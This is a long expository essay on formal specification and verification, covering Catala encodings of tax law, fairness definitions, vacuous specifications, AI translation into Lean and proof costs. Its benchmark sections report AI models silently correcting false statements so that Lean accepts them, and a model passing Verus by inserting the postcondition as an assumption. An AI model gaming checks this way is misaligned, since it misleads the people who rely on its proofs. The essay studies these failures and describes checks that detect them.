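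Merigoux, Chataing and Protzenko (2021) introduced the programming language Catala for law that deals in well-defined entities and doesn't normally call for human judgment, such as taxes, pensions and family benefits. Their main example is section 121 of the US tax code, on the sale of a home. Sellers generally pay no tax on the gain if they owned the home and lived in it as their principal residence for at least two of the previous five years. Later paragraphs limit the untaxed gain to $250,000, raise the limit to $500,000 for certain married couples, deny the benefit to anyone who used it on another sale in the past two years, and restore the $500,000 limit for some surviving spouses who sell within two years of the death.

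Programmers normally put special cases first, but Catala keeps the order of the statute by using default logic, in which a rule's conclusion follows if its condition holds and none of its listed exceptions applies. Lawyers can therefore compare each paragraph of the statute with the code beside it. Merigoux and colleagues also coded the French family benefits, which take up 27 articles of the Social Security Code. When they compared their version with the source code of an official online calculator, they found that the calculator left out an exemption from the income cap for one-child families in overseas territories.

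The surviving spouse's two-year deadline is ambiguous if the death occurred on February 29. Monat, Fromherz and Merigoux (2024), in *Formalizing Date Arithmetic and Statically Detecting Ambiguities for the Law*, found that Java's standard date library puts the date two years later at February 28, while a common command-line tool gives March 1. If someone's spouse died on February 29, 2024, and they sold the house on March 1, 2026, whether up to $250,000 of gain is taxed could depend on which date is used. French civil procedure has an article that rounds court deadlines down, but other branches of law may round differently or have no rule.

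Monat and colleagues built a tool that detects date calculations whose result depends on rounding, and it found several in a Catala implementation of the French housing benefits. The date library in the OCaml package *catala* lets programmers round up, round down or stop with an error. When the law doesn't specify how to round, only stopping leaves the decision to someone with the authority to make it.

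Some administrations keep track of such decisions. In its Catala project, DGFiP, the French tax administration, labels points that need legal interpretation, points under legal research, and interpretations it has validated. Elsewhere, programmers have settled questions without anyone noticing. In *Rules, Computation and Politics. Scrutinizing Unnoticed Programming Choices in French Housing Benefits*, researchers without access to the official program rebuilt the calculation and met the officials who write the housing law. They identified three types of unnoticed choice by developers, which they call imprecision, simplification and invisibilization. When software also enforces the law, such choices take effect before any judge sees a case. *When logic lays down the law* (2018) therefore argues for exact wording in the EU's rest rules for truck and bus drivers, which computers apply to recorded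 driving times.

Tax rules also fail the stability condition, at least if the specification has no dates in it. France limits how much income tax a family can save for each extra half-share, the unit in which the tax code counts dependants. impots.gouv.fr's *Aide-mémoire des années non prescrites* (2026) gives the limit as €1,759 for 2023, €1,791 for 2024 and €1,807 for 2025. The tax office can still reassess all three years in 2026, so its software needs three versions of the rule.

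Programmers also can't count on a new version of the tax law arriving on schedule. Service-Public's *Income tax* explains that France entered 2026 without a budget law, and that a special law let the government keep collecting taxes on the old scales until one passed. A specification can handle this if it takes the date as an input, but someone must still encode each amendment and check that the proof holds.

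Language models can speed up the encoding. *Closing the Loop* (2026) cites an experiment on French tax law in which 88.8% of the Catala code from GPT-4.1, by now an old model, had valid syntax. But code with valid syntax can still compute the wrong tax. A better check is to produce several encodings of the same provision and look for cases where they disagree, since each disagreement points to a mistake or a gap in the law. *Grading Executable Legal Rules Against Independent Records* (2026) mentions a project that did this for EU provisions, using a solver to search for the cases.

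Logic may be the easier part of specifying a law formally. *By Their Fruits You Will Know Them* (2026) reports that failures in AI-written encodings of the EU's data protection regulation came mostly from choices about abstraction and less from logical errors. *Implementing Computational Law in Wolfram Language for the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) proposes that language models translate the law, formal systems verify the result, and humans adjudicate.

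### Vehicles in the park

The Catala version of section 121 takes as input the periods when the seller used the house as a principal residence, but doesn't define "principal residence". If someone spends the week in a city apartment and long weekends at a lake house, a person has to decide which home is the principal one before running the program. Formalized statutes often leave the terms that are hard to define to whoever supplies the inputs.

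Philosophers say that such words have an open texture, a term that Friedrich Waismann introduced in 1945 and distinguished from vagueness. "Heap" is vague because nobody knows how many grains make one, and stipulating a number would fix that. Sharpening a definition doesn't remove open texture, because people can't foresee every kind of case.

H. L. A. Hart brought the idea into legal philosophy. In a 1958 essay he considered a rule that forbids vehicles in a park. The rule plainly covers cars, but it is unclear whether it covers bicycles, roller skates or toy cars. Hart thought that general words have a core of settled cases and a penumbra of doubtful ones, in which an official has to choose. Lon Fuller replied that even the core depends on the rule's purpose. He asked whether the rule would keep out a working military truck that local people wanted to put on a pedestal as a war memorial.

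If Hart was right, a program could decide the core cases and refer the doubtful ones to a person, as long as it could tell them apart. Fuller's truck suggests that it sometimes couldn't, because the truck is a doubtful case with all the features by which a program would recognize a vehicle. A legislature can avoid the problem by defining a vehicle as, say, anything with a motor, but then the rule bans motorized wheelchairs and allows a horse and cart. Merigoux and colleagues note that Layman Allen, who in 1956 proposed symbolic logic as a tool for legal drafting, thought courts should keep some power to fill gaps in the law.

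"Do no harm" is even harder to specify. A surgeon's incision is an injury, and whether it is also a harm depends on what would have happened to the patient without it, which no sensor records. People agree about nearly every case of "pedestrian", but nobody can define the word in terms of a camera's pixel values. Machine learning uses labeled pictures instead of a definition, and the labels give the right answer only for those pictures.

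### Two definitions of fairness

*Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* gives fairness in loan decisions as an example of an idea that may be too abstract to encode completely. Researchers have nevertheless written several precise definitions of fairness, but a system usually can't satisfy all of them.

A dispute over COMPAS, a score that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend, made the conflict widely known. In 2016, journalists at ProPublica reported that among defendants who did not reoffend, black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have been labeled high-risk. The company behind the score replied that the label was about equally reliable for both groups. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) showed that the two findings are mathematically linked.

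The base rate p is the share of a group who reoffend. The positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of people with a high-risk label who reoffend. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of non-reoffenders who get the label, and the false negative rate (FNR) is the share of reoffenders who don't. For any group:

> FPR = p/(1 − p) · (1 − PPV)/PPV · (1 − FNR)

This follows from counting people. Suppose two groups of 1,000 people have base rates of 0.5 and 0.2, with a positive predictive value (PPV) of 0.8 and a false negative rate (FNR) of 0.2 in both.

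| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffenders | 500 | 200 |
| Reoffenders with the label (80%) | 400 | 160 |
| Everyone with the label, if 80% of them reoffend | 500 | 200 |
| Non-reoffenders with the label | 100 | 40 |
| All non-reoffenders | 500 | 800 |
| False positive rate | 0.20 | 0.05 |

A non-reoffender in group A is four times as likely to get the label as a non-reoffender in group B, although the label is right 80% of the time in both groups. If a court requires a false positive rate of 0.20 in both groups and leaves the false negative rate alone, 160 non-reoffenders in group B get the label along with 160 reoffenders. The label is then right half the time in group B, compared with 80% in group A. A third definition, statistical parity, requires the same share of each group to get the label. The original numbers violate that too, since 50% of group A and 20% of group B get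 the label.

In the Florida data on COMPAS, the base rates were 51% for black defendants and 39% for white defendants. If the positive predictive value and false negative rate were equal for both groups, the identity would make the false positive rate about 1.6 times as high for black defendants. The actual false negative rate was lower for black defendants, which raises their false positive rate further. The base rates are open to question because the data record new arrests, and police may be quicker to arrest members of one group for the same conduct. The identity still holds for arrests, but the machine has no access to reoffending itself.

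The conflict disappears if the base rates are equal or if the tool never labels a harmless person high-risk. Otherwise, equalizing one measure shifts the difference to another. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives an example with base rates of 50% and 30%. With a threshold of 50% estimated risk for both groups, the false positive rates are 26.7% and 9.3%. Lowering the second group's threshold to 30% brings its false positive and false negative rates close to those of the first. But by the identity, the second group's PPV then drops from 68.5% to about 54%, and a person with a 40% estimated risk gets the label in the second group but not in the first.

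There are arguments for and against giving up equal false positive rates as a definition of fairness. Someone who would not have reoffended has good reason to care about the false positive rate, since it is their chance of being wrongly labelled. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018) objects that the rate is a poor guide to how a group is faring. Suppose police arrest another 500 people from group A who pose no risk, and none of them gets the label. The false positive rate falls from 0.20 to 0.10, although the same 100 people are still wrongly labelled and 500 more have been arrested. Less accurate predictions can sometimes lower the rate too. *Fairness in machine learning* (2020) also argues against equal false positive rates as a measure of fairness.

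These objections are good reasons not to make equal rates the sole target, but they don't show that a fourfold difference is acceptable. Chouldechova describes fairness as a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one. People can use the identity to avoid searching for a tool that can't exist. But choosing a criterion means deciding who should bear the errors, and no proof can make that decision. Once a court or legislature has chosen, the criterion can go into a specification like any other.

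### Working with part of a specification

In *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, Doshi-Velez and Kim argue that the main reason to want interpretable systems is that people can't always specify the whole problem. For example, a clinical system might aim to control cholesterol without taking into account whether patients will keep to the treatment. If it can explain its recommendations, a doctor may notice what is missing. Doshi-Velez and Kim exempt systems whose mistakes have no serious consequences and systems that have proved themselves in long use, and they give postal code sorting and aircraft collision avoidance as examples. Explanations help only if the reader knows enough to spot the gap, and they put no limit on how often the system goes wrong.

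Specialists in formal verification also regard specification as a central difficulty for AI, but they tend to look for a different way to state the problem. They may require the whole car to keep a minimum distance from any object, instead of defining a pedestrian, and then work out what the camera software must deliver to meet that requirement. The requirement uses distances and speeds, which engineers can define, but it still depends on a model of the road and the sensors.

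Other partial specifications apply to the network itself. Dolcetti, Arceri and colleagues, in *On the Verification of ML Systems and Models*, describe three kinds, called safety, robustness and fairness. A network is robust around a given picture if small changes to the picture never change the network's answer. This is useful when someone may be tampering with the input, but it doesn't require the answer to be right, so a network that labels every picture "pedestrian" is robust. Dolcetti and colleagues also warn that treating groups equally may conflict with treating similar individuals alike, so even partial specifications can be incompatible.

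A lender could prove that a higher income never lowers an applicant's score if nothing else changes, which would rule out one kind of absurd refusal. It could also prove that the score never uses race as an input, but the score could still depend on a substitute for race. Doshi-Velez and Kortz point out that AI systems can easily reconstruct sensitive facts from other data, such as age and gender from shopping patterns. They conclude that developers need to collect the protected facts to test whether a system is using a substitute for them. The lender therefore needs statistical evidence about outcomes as well as the proof about inputs.

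A hospital can't specify "do no harm" for a pump that delivers painkillers, but it can require that the pump never deliver more than a set dose in any hour. Unlike "do no harm", the dose limit is easy to state in terms the pump can measure, and hardly anyone would dispute it. A proof that the pump obeys the limit is useful because an overdose can kill the first time it happens, and trials may be too small to reveal a fault that appears once in a million hours. But a pump that never delivers anything also meets the requirement, just as a function that always returns 0 met the weak specification in the Dafny tutorial, so the hospital still needs trials to find out whether patients get enough relief.

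## Writing a specification and checking that it says what was meant

Even a specification as simple as a dose limit for a painkiller pump is easy to get wrong. Suppose a hospital allows 10 units an hour, meaning in any period of 60 minutes, but a programmer requires the pump to deliver at most 10 units between one full hour and the next. A pump that gives 10 units at 1:59 and another 10 at 2:01 exceeds the hospital's limit, but it meets the programmer's specification, and a proof checker will accept a proof that it does.

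### Preconditions, postconditions and invariants

A function's specification usually combines a precondition, which limits the inputs, with a postcondition, which describes the acceptable outputs. *Verus-SpecGym* (Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a function that finds the leftmost position of a number k in a sorted list, counting from 0, and returns −1 if k isn't there.

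> Precondition: no number in the list is smaller than the one before it.  
> Postcondition: if the result is −1, k is not in the list. Otherwise, the result is the position where k first appears.

Either part can be too strict or too loose.

| Mistake | Case that exposes it |
|---|---|
| Precondition too strict: each number must be larger than the one before | Excludes 10, 20, 20, 20, 30, which is a valid list |
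| Precondition too loose: any list will do | Admits 3, 2, 3, which is out of order |
| Postcondition too strict: the result must be a position in the list | Rejects −1 when k is 24 and the list is 10, 20, 20, 20, 30 |
| Postcondition too loose: any position of k will do | Accepts position 3 when k is 20, although 20 first appears at position 1 |

If the precondition is too loose or the postcondition too strict, the program has to do more than intended, so the proof usually fails and somebody notices. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *VerusEval*, altered the specifications of programs that had already passed Verus, a verifier for the programming language Rust. Verification failed for 729 of 845 loosened preconditions and 691 of 948 tightened postconditions. A precondition that is too strict or a postcondition that is too loose is more dangerous, because the proof succeeds but guarantees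 less than people think.

A pump runs continuously, so its specification needs an invariant, a property that holds at the start and that every step preserves. Here, the invariant is that the pump has delivered at most 10 units in the past 60 minutes. It holds when the pump is switched on, because nothing has flowed yet. Waiting can only lower the total, and the program allows a new dose only if the total stays within 10. Since no step can break the invariant, it always holds. Proofs about loops also use invariants. In the search above, the invariant is that the leftmost k, if there is one, lies in the part of the list that the program hasn't yet ruled out.

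### A sort that returns nothing

A specification for sorting might require only that no item in the output is smaller than the one before it. A program that ignores its input and returns an empty list meets this specification, because an empty list has no items out of order. Logicians call a statement of the form "every X is Y" vacuously true when there are no Xs. The table adds requirements one at a time and shows an output that still passes when the input is 3, 1, 3.

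| Requirement added | Output that passes |
|---|---|
| The output is in order | The empty list |
| It has as many items as the input | 0, 0, 0 |
| Every item in it occurs in the input | 3, 3, 3 |
| Every item in the input occurs in it | 1, 1, 3 |
| Each value occurs equally often in both | 1, 3, 3 only |

The last requirement makes the three before it redundant. An experienced programmer would write that requirement straight away, but similar omissions occur in practice. Wang and colleagues show a machine-written specification for a function that returns the shortest list in a collection. It specifies the length of the result but does not require the result to come from the collection. Given the lists [1, 2] and [3], the function could return [9] and still satisfy the specification.

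### A false theorem and an empty one

The mathematician Kevin Buzzard gives an example of the opposite mistake in *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on the Xena blog. Fermat's Last Theorem concerns positive whole numbers. A careless version in Lean reads:

> For all a, b, c and n in ℕ, if n ≥ 3, then aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ.

In Lean, ℕ includes zero, so a = b = c = 0 with n = 3 is a counterexample. Lean accepts the statement as well-formed, but nobody can prove it, so the mistake does little harm to someone trying to prove it. It would do a lot of harm as an assumption, because anything follows from a false assumption, including whatever theorem the author hoped to prove.

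Assumptions can also be impossible without looking it. Cornish, Ghinassi and colleagues (2026), in *FaithformBench*, took a correct piece of algebra, that if 3^x = 5 then 3^(x+2) = 45, and changed the 45 to 51. They gave the false version to Kimina, an AI model trained to translate mathematics into Lean, which produced:

> For every natural number x, if 3^x = 5, then 3^(x+2) = 51.

The powers of 3 are 1, 3, 9, 27 and so on, so no natural number satisfies the hypothesis. The theorem is therefore vacuously true, and would be with any other number in place of 51. If x can be a real number, the hypothesis holds when x is about 1.465, and the conclusion is then false, as it should be. Kimina had used real numbers for the correct version of the same step. Lean correctly accepts a proof of the theorem, but the theorem's truth is no longer evidence about the algebra it came from.

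### How often machines misstate the problem

Cornish and colleagues measured how common this is. They took 12,784 steps from mathematical solutions that people had marked as error-free, and had a language model slightly alter each step in a way meant to make it false. Eight AI systems translated both versions into Lean, and an automatic prover tried to prove or refute every translation. If the prover proved the translation of a false step, the system had silently corrected the step. All four systems trained specifically for translation often did this, and the one that did best on correct steps generally did it most. The four general-purpose models did it much less. The test gives only a lower bound on how often translations are unfaithful. For example, a system that translated every true step as 0 = 0 and every false step as 0 = 1 would get a perfect score.

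Silent correction probably happens because developers train and run these systems to produce something that Lean will accept. *LeanSide* (2026) describes a tool that checks students' proofs by translating each step into Lean. Experts judged its translations unfaithful for 18 of 1,038 correct steps and 22 of 117 incorrect ones. In 12 cases, the student had made a small mistake, such as leaving out a transpose so that the dimensions of two matrices no longer matched. Lean could not compile a faithful translation, so the tool kept revising until it had corrected the mistake.

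*Beyond Compilation* (Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues, 2026) found the same pressure in an agent built on GPT-5.2. The agent translated 227 statements from university textbooks, without their proofs, and could use Lean's error messages, a search tool and drafts from another AI model. Of its translations, 87.2% compiled, but only 57.7% both compiled and kept the meaning according to two AI judges. (Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, give 89.5% and 60.5% for this agent, but the current version of *Beyond Compilation* has the lower figures.) Three human reviewers then examined all 67 translations that had compiled but failed the judges, and at least two reviewers agreed that 54 were wrong. Averaged across combinations of tools, access to error messages raised the share that compiled by 49 percentage points, but 22 of those points were translations that failed the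 judges.

Newer AI models do much better at this task. Without any tools, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 produced translations that compiled for 94.3% and 96.0% of the statements, and GPT-5.2, acting as judge, accepted translations of 83.3% of the statements from each model. Two other AI reviewers, which Zhang and colleagues had tested against human labels, classified only 4 of the 54 translations the judge rejected as real errors. In nine cases where the judge had graded two translations differently, Lean proved them equivalent. However, these reviewers miss about one error in six, and nobody reviewed the accepted translations. The textbooks are also public, so the newer models may have seen them in training.

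A judge that was good enough for weak translators can be misleading about strong ones. Suppose it wrongly rejects 10% of faithful translations and wrongly accepts 10% of unfaithful ones. If a weak translator produces 300 unfaithful translations in 1,000, the judge rejects 270 of them and 70 faithful ones, so 79% of its rejections are correct. If a strong translator produces only 10 unfaithful translations in 1,000, the judge rejects 9 of them and 99 faithful ones, so only 8% of its rejections are correct.

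Program specifications have been harder than this for AI models, at least those of early 2026. Agarwal and colleagues built 581 tasks from Codeforces, a site for programming contests. The AI model reads a problem in English and writes a precondition and a postcondition. Together these must give the right verdict on every test case. Gemini 3.1 Pro succeeded on 77.8% of the tasks, GPT-5.3-Codex on 57.8% and Claude Opus 4.6 on 51.1%. Writing the program was often easier than specifying it. GPT-5.3-Codex wrote a working Python program for 153 of 187 problems that it had specified wrongly. When it judged 191 of its own faulty specifications, it accepted 49 of them.

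Wang and colleagues had somewhat older AI models write specifications and proofs for existing programs. Verus accepted 7,081 of the results that the researchers could evaluate. Only 42.3% of these passed three further checks, for vacuous clauses, wrong verdicts on test cases, and equivalence to a reference specification. More than half of the rest failed only because Verus didn't manage to prove them equivalent to the reference, which doesn't show that they are wrong. Wang and colleagues had a counterexample or a proof of vacuity for about 1,700, or 24% of the accepted results.

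*SysMoBench* concerns the model of the program, the other part of the trusted base that a person or a machine has to write. It uses TLA+, a language that describes a system as a set of states and the actions that change them. Companies including Amazon and Microsoft use TLA+ to check critical infrastructure (*SysMoBench* (2025)). The benchmark's developers got the idea when they asked Claude to describe how the database Etcd implements Raft, a published method for keeping copies of data in agreement. Claude's description was polished and passed the standard tools, but it was essentially the one in the Raft paper's appendix and had little to do with Etcd.

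The benchmark therefore compares descriptions with real code. Its developers record a running system, split the recording into single steps, and test whether the description allows each one. SIGOPS's *Can LLMs model real-world systems in TLA+* reports that leading language models score near 100% on syntax for eleven systems, but average about 46% on agreement with the code and 41% on invariants. In ZooKeeper, for example, a server's new vote replaces its old one, but Claude Sonnet's description kept both, so it could reach vote counts that the real system never produces. These scores seem to reflect how people use the models more than a fixed limit, since Specula, an agent the same team built for this work, gets full marks on both measures. Even full marks cover only the recorded steps. One recording of a lock never used one of the lock's operations, so the test could not check how the description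 handled it.

### Is faithful translation impossible?

Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, argue that faithful translation from ordinary language into Lean is "harder than any computational problem". Their proof uses an unusual textbook. Its author numbers all the polynomials with whole-number coefficients in n and nine other variables. For polynomial number e, the author defines N as the smallest natural number n for which the equation

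> p_e(n, x₁, …, x₉) = 0

has no solution in natural numbers. The author then sets r = 1/(N + 1) and remarks that (r + 1)² = r² + 2r + 1. The algebra is trivial, but if the equation has a solution for every n, then N doesn't exist and the remark is about nothing. Bastounis and colleagues require a faithful translator to recognize this and decline to translate.

No program can always tell whether N exists. By a theorem about such equations, anyone can turn a computer program into a polynomial whose equation has a solution for n exactly when the program halts on input n. So N exists exactly when the program runs forever on at least one input. Turing proved that no algorithm can decide in general whether a program halts on a given input. Deciding whether it halts on every input is harder, and would remain impossible even with a device that could always answer Turing's question. Bastounis and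 colleagues then nest more phrases of the form "for every" and "there is" in the definition of N, and each additional alternation makes the question harder. A translator that could handle all these definitions would have to solve problems at every level of this hierarchy. They use "any computational problem" to mean any problem in this hierarchy, since the translator's task is itself a computational problem and can't be harder than itself.

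The theorem covers a translator that must answer every text in an infinite family with either a faithful translation or a correct refusal. It doesn't cover one that sometimes answers "I don't know". It also assumes the translator must settle whether N exists. A translator could instead include the existence of N in the statement as an explicit hypothesis and leave it to whoever attempts the proof. Mathematicians routinely state conjectures in Lean before knowing whether they are true.

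People can still check particular statements, because the theorem rules out a single method that works for all cases, but not a proof about one case. Bastounis and colleagues give a simple example, the polynomial x₁ + x₂ − n. Setting x₁ = n and x₂ = 0 solves the equation for every n, so N doesn't exist. Lean still accepts a translation of the remark, because its library function for the smallest element of a set of natural numbers returns 0 when the set is empty. That makes N = 0 and r = 1, and the algebra holds. A reviewer who asked for a proof that N exists would soon discover the problem. The specification of a sort or a pump has no such equation. The usual difficulty there is that what a person meant isn't a formal object, so a person has to judge whether the specification matches it.

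Their other examples concern proofs rather than theorems. OpenAI published a proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, can blow up in finite time, along with a version in Lean. The theorem is proved, but one estimate in the written paper needs four extra derivatives of a function where the closest Lean version needs five, and another has a different bound and derivation in Lean. Readers therefore can't assume that Lean has checked each step of the written argument.

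### Checking a specification

The easiest check is to read the statement and every definition it depends on, which doesn't require reading the proof. Buzzard reports that OpenAI released Lean code with 290 mathematics papers in October 2026, and that for about 38 of them the code doesn't include a statement of the paper's main theorem. OpenAI never said that it did. But there can be a lot to read. The classification of finite simple groups, which the company Axiom has proved in Lean, depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and Buzzard has met nobody who claims to have checked them all.

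Readers also need to know the library's conventions. One translation in the study by Zhang and colleagues is the claim that any nonempty set of square matrices closed under products and inverses contains the identity matrix. Lean's library defines the inverse of a non-invertible matrix as zero, so the set containing only the zero matrix is a counterexample. One of three human reviewers still gave this translation 10 out of 10. AI reviewers can do worse. In spring 2026, Meta announced that it had translated 26 textbooks into Lean, with other AI systems doing most of the checking. Meta reported 56% of the target statements in one book as done. Bastounis and colleagues quote a Lean user who looked at that book and could not find a statement without a fatal error.

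A program can search for assumptions that nobody authorized. *Reducing the Costs of Proof Synthesis on Rust Systems* (2026) shows a language model's "proof" that passed Verus because the model had inserted the postcondition as an assumption. Comparing the file's assumptions before and after the model worked on it catches this.

The next check is to prove consequences that any correct specification should have. A sorting specification should imply that the output is as long as the input, and for a list of numbers it should allow only one output. The version that accepts an empty list fails both tests. A proof of the main theorem is also evidence that the theorem is stated correctly. Buzzard considers Axiom's proof the strongest evidence that its statement of the classification is right, presumably because a mistake in defining one of the groups would probably have made the theorem false. But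 a proof doesn't rule out a vacuous statement, which is easier to prove than the right one.

Reviewers should then try the specification on known good and bad cases. Bad cases are easy to neglect, but without them GPT-5.3-Codex would have scored 77% instead of 58% on the Codeforces tasks. Many of the bad cases came from "hacks", inputs that contestants had designed to break each other's programs. Even so, when Wang and colleagues made 943 small changes to specifications that matched their references, their test cases detected only 82% of the changes. One undetected change deleted the requirement that a number N be positive. Every invalid input in the tests also broke another requirement, so the changed specification still rejected them all. It therefore helps to include bad cases that break only one requirement each.

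Every theorem with hypotheses and every function with a precondition should come with an example that satisfies them. Trying to find one would have failed at once for 3^x = 5 in the natural numbers. The example should be an ordinary one, since a precondition may admit one odd input and exclude everything that occurs in use. For a system that keeps running, Tolmach and Klaus warn of invariants that hold only because the interesting states never arise, so the reviewer should also show that the modeled pump can deliver a dose. Completely empty specifications are fairly rare. Among the results that Verus accepted, Wang and colleagues found an impossible precondition in about 0.1% and a postcondition that any result satisfies in 1.4%. Partial omissions are much more common, and this check doesn't find them.

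Altering the program can reveal some of those omissions. For example, a reviewer might make the sort drop duplicates and rerun the verifier. If the proof still passes, the specification doesn't forbid dropping duplicates. A failed proof is weaker evidence that the specification is sound, because the proof may contain hints, such as loop invariants, that no longer fit the altered code. Theorems can be tested in a similar way. Kimina's theorem is still provable after 51 is changed to 52, which suggests that the original statement doesn't say what was meant.

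The check that takes the most work is to have a second party write the specification from the same informal description, without seeing the first version, and then try to prove that each implies the other. This can succeed even when the two look quite different. Zhang and colleagues compared 183 pairs of accepted translations, and automated tools proved 113 pairs equivalent, including 67 worded differently in Lean. The tools couldn't settle the other 70. When two specifications differ in meaning, the comparison doesn't show which one is wrong. Wang and colleagues flagged 61 of their 762 reference specifications as suspicious, and reviewers found likely defects in 36. Repairing one of these made it equivalent to 10 of the 11 machine-written specifications that had failed to match it.

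The second party's errors also have to be independent of the first's. Two language models asked to specify Etcd may both reproduce the Raft paper, and two programmers may both take "10 units an hour" to mean clock hours. In either case the two specifications would agree but both be wrong, so the hospital staff who set the limit still need to look at a case like the doses at 1:59 and 2:01.

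## Proving that a program meets its specification

Once the hospital staff have agreed on the dose limit, someone has to prove that the pump's program never exceeds it. If the program is short, a person can write the proof by hand. For longer programs, programmers use automated solvers, which search for a proof, and proof assistants, which check every step of a proof that a person or another program has written. In 2026, AI models took over much of the writing and produced proofs millions of lines long.

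### Carrying conditions through code

In 1969, Tony Hoare published a set of rules for reasoning about programs, building on earlier work by Robert Floyd. Each rule links a condition that holds before a piece of code to one that holds after it. The rule for assignment works backward. Suppose the pump's program counts the units delivered with d := d + 1, which raises d by one, and d must be at most 10 afterwards. Replacing d with d + 1 in that condition gives d + 1 ≤ 10, so d must be at most 9 beforehand. For several assignments in a row, we work back from the last to the first.

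A loop also needs an invariant, because nobody knows in advance how many times it will run. This program divides a by b through repeated subtraction, with the precondition that a ≥ 0 and b > 0:

> q := 0  
> r := a  
> while r ≥ b: r := r − b, then q := q + 1

If a is 17 and b is 5, r takes the values 17, 12, 7 and 2, while q counts up to 3. The specification says that q is the quotient and r the remainder:

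> a = q·b + r and 0 ≤ r < b

For the invariant we use a = q·b + r and r ≥ 0. The proof has four steps:

1. At the start, q = 0 and r = a, so the invariant says that a = 0·b + a and a ≥ 0. Both are true.
2. The invariant must hold after each round. Working backward, we replace q with q + 1 and then r with r − b, which gives a = (q + 1)·b + (r − b) and r − b ≥ 0. This simplifies to a = q·b + r and r ≥ b. The equation held before the round, and the program enters the loop only if r ≥ b.
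3. The loop stops only when r < b. Together with the invariant, that is the specification.
4. Each round lowers r by at least 1, because b > 0, and r never drops below 0. The loop therefore ends after at most a rounds.

The first three steps don't depend on b being positive. If b is 0, the program subtracts 0 forever, but the steps are still valid because they only establish what is true if the loop ends. Computer scientists call this a proof of partial correctness. With the fourth step, it becomes a proof of total correctness. "Proved correct" can mean either, so it helps to ask which is meant, since a program that hangs on every input is partially correct for any specification.

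### Solvers and proof assistants

The second step was routine algebra once we had the invariant, and a computer can do most of it. A tool such as Dafny turns the code, the specification and the invariant into a list of formulas, and a solver tries to prove each one by looking for a counterexample. For this step, it looks for values of a, b, q and r that satisfy both the invariant and r ≥ b, but for which the invariant fails after one more round. If the solver can show that there are none, the step holds.

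Solvers can always prove or disprove formulas that only add and compare integers, given enough time. But the formulas for even this small loop contain the product q·b, so a solver may fail to prove one that is true. The programmer then has to add hints, such as intermediate claims or a quantity that shrinks with each pass through the loop. Dafny's *The Cost of Bugs and of Verification* (2025) points out that most developers have never learned the logic needed to write these hints.

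A small edit to the code can also redirect the solver's search and cause a proof that previously worked to fail. Leonardo de Moura, who created the widely used solver Z3, saw this happen at Microsoft and started Lean in 2013 partly in response. A solver is also a large program, and a bug in it could make it accept a false formula.

Proof assistants such as Lean, Rocq (formerly called Coq) and Isabelle reduce that risk. A person or an AI model builds the proof with commands called tactics. Tactics may run a solver or any other program, but a proof checker called the kernel still has to accept the result. Lean's kernel treats a theorem as a type and a proof as a program of that type. For example, a proof of "if A, then B" is a function that turns any proof of A into a proof of B, and the kernel checks that the function has this type.

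Checking everything in a kernel used to make verification slower. Velvet, a tool in Lean that works much like Dafny, ran about three times slower than Dafny. After the Lean developers rebuilt the underlying framework, they reported preliminary results in which Velvet ran faster than Dafny on 24 of 27 benchmarks.

### Rice's theorem

No tool can decide for every program whether it meets its specification. Henry Gordon Rice proved this in the early 1950s for every property of what a program computes, except properties that all programs have or that no program has.

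Suppose an algorithm D could tell whether any given program returns the larger of two numbers a and b. Take any program P and any input x, and write a new program that runs P on x, ignores the result, and then returns the larger of a and b. If P halts on x, the new program is correct. If P runs forever, the new program never returns a result, so it is incorrect. D's output for the new program would therefore show whether P halts on x. No algorithm can determine this for every program and input, so D cannot exist. To prove the same for "never crashes", we make the new program crash after P finishes.

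Rice's theorem rules out an algorithm that always answers, and is always right, about whether a program meets its specification. Dafny does not always answer. It may fail to verify a correct program, and the programmer then adds a hint or rewrites the code. Proof assistants avoid the problem by checking a proof that somebody has already found. An algorithm can always do this, though finding the proof can be arbitrarily hard.

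Programmers can also avoid code that is hard to reason about. For example, a loop might halve a number if it is even, and triple it and add one if it is odd, until it reaches 1. The Collatz conjecture is that this loop ends for every positive whole number, and mathematicians failed for decades to prove or disprove it. An engineer who has to prove that a loop ends would choose one like the division above, where it is easy to see that r keeps decreasing. The developers of seL4, an operating system kernel, wrote it in a restricted form of C without "goto" jumps or pointers to local variables. They also mostly kept interrupts off while it ran, so they had fewer sequences of events to consider.

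### What proofs used to cost

Even so, verifying the seL4 kernel took a lot of work. Its developers finished the main proof in 2009, using Isabelle to show that the C code does only what an abstract description of the kernel allows. *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025) puts the proof at 200,000 lines for 8,700 lines of C, or 23 lines of proof per line of code, and the effort at 20 person-years. About nine of those person-years went into tools and libraries that other projects could reuse.

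CompCert, a C compiler, took about 3 person-years and 42,000 lines of Rocq, according to *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs*. Its proof shows that the compiled program behaves as the source code does. In 2011, researchers at the University of Utah tested eleven C compilers on randomly generated programs and found more than 325 bugs. They found bugs in CompCert too, but only in the parts that its proof didn't cover at the time.

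Theorem Labs' *lf-lean* estimates that landmark projects of this kind produced a median of 2,558 verified lines per person-year. At that rate, verifying a million-line program would take almost 400 person-years. Few organizations outside aviation, defense and cryptography considered paying for that.

### Proofs by the million lines

AI models changed this within about a year. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* describes an experiment in which Claude Opus 4.6 proved one stage of a compiler correct in about four days, in 7,800 lines. The researcher who ran the experiment had spent several months on a similar proof by hand.

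Theorem, a verification company, had AI models translate all 1,276 statements of a textbook from Rocq to Lean and prove each translation equivalent to the original. The models did 97% of them alone. People spent about 15 hours on six hard statements that were blocking the rest. By the company's own estimate, the whole job would have taken 2.75 person-years by hand. The models never succeeded with more than nine interdependent statements at once, so the company gave them one at a time and let them take the verified ones as given. A program generated all 1,276 specifications from the source text, so people only had to review that program.

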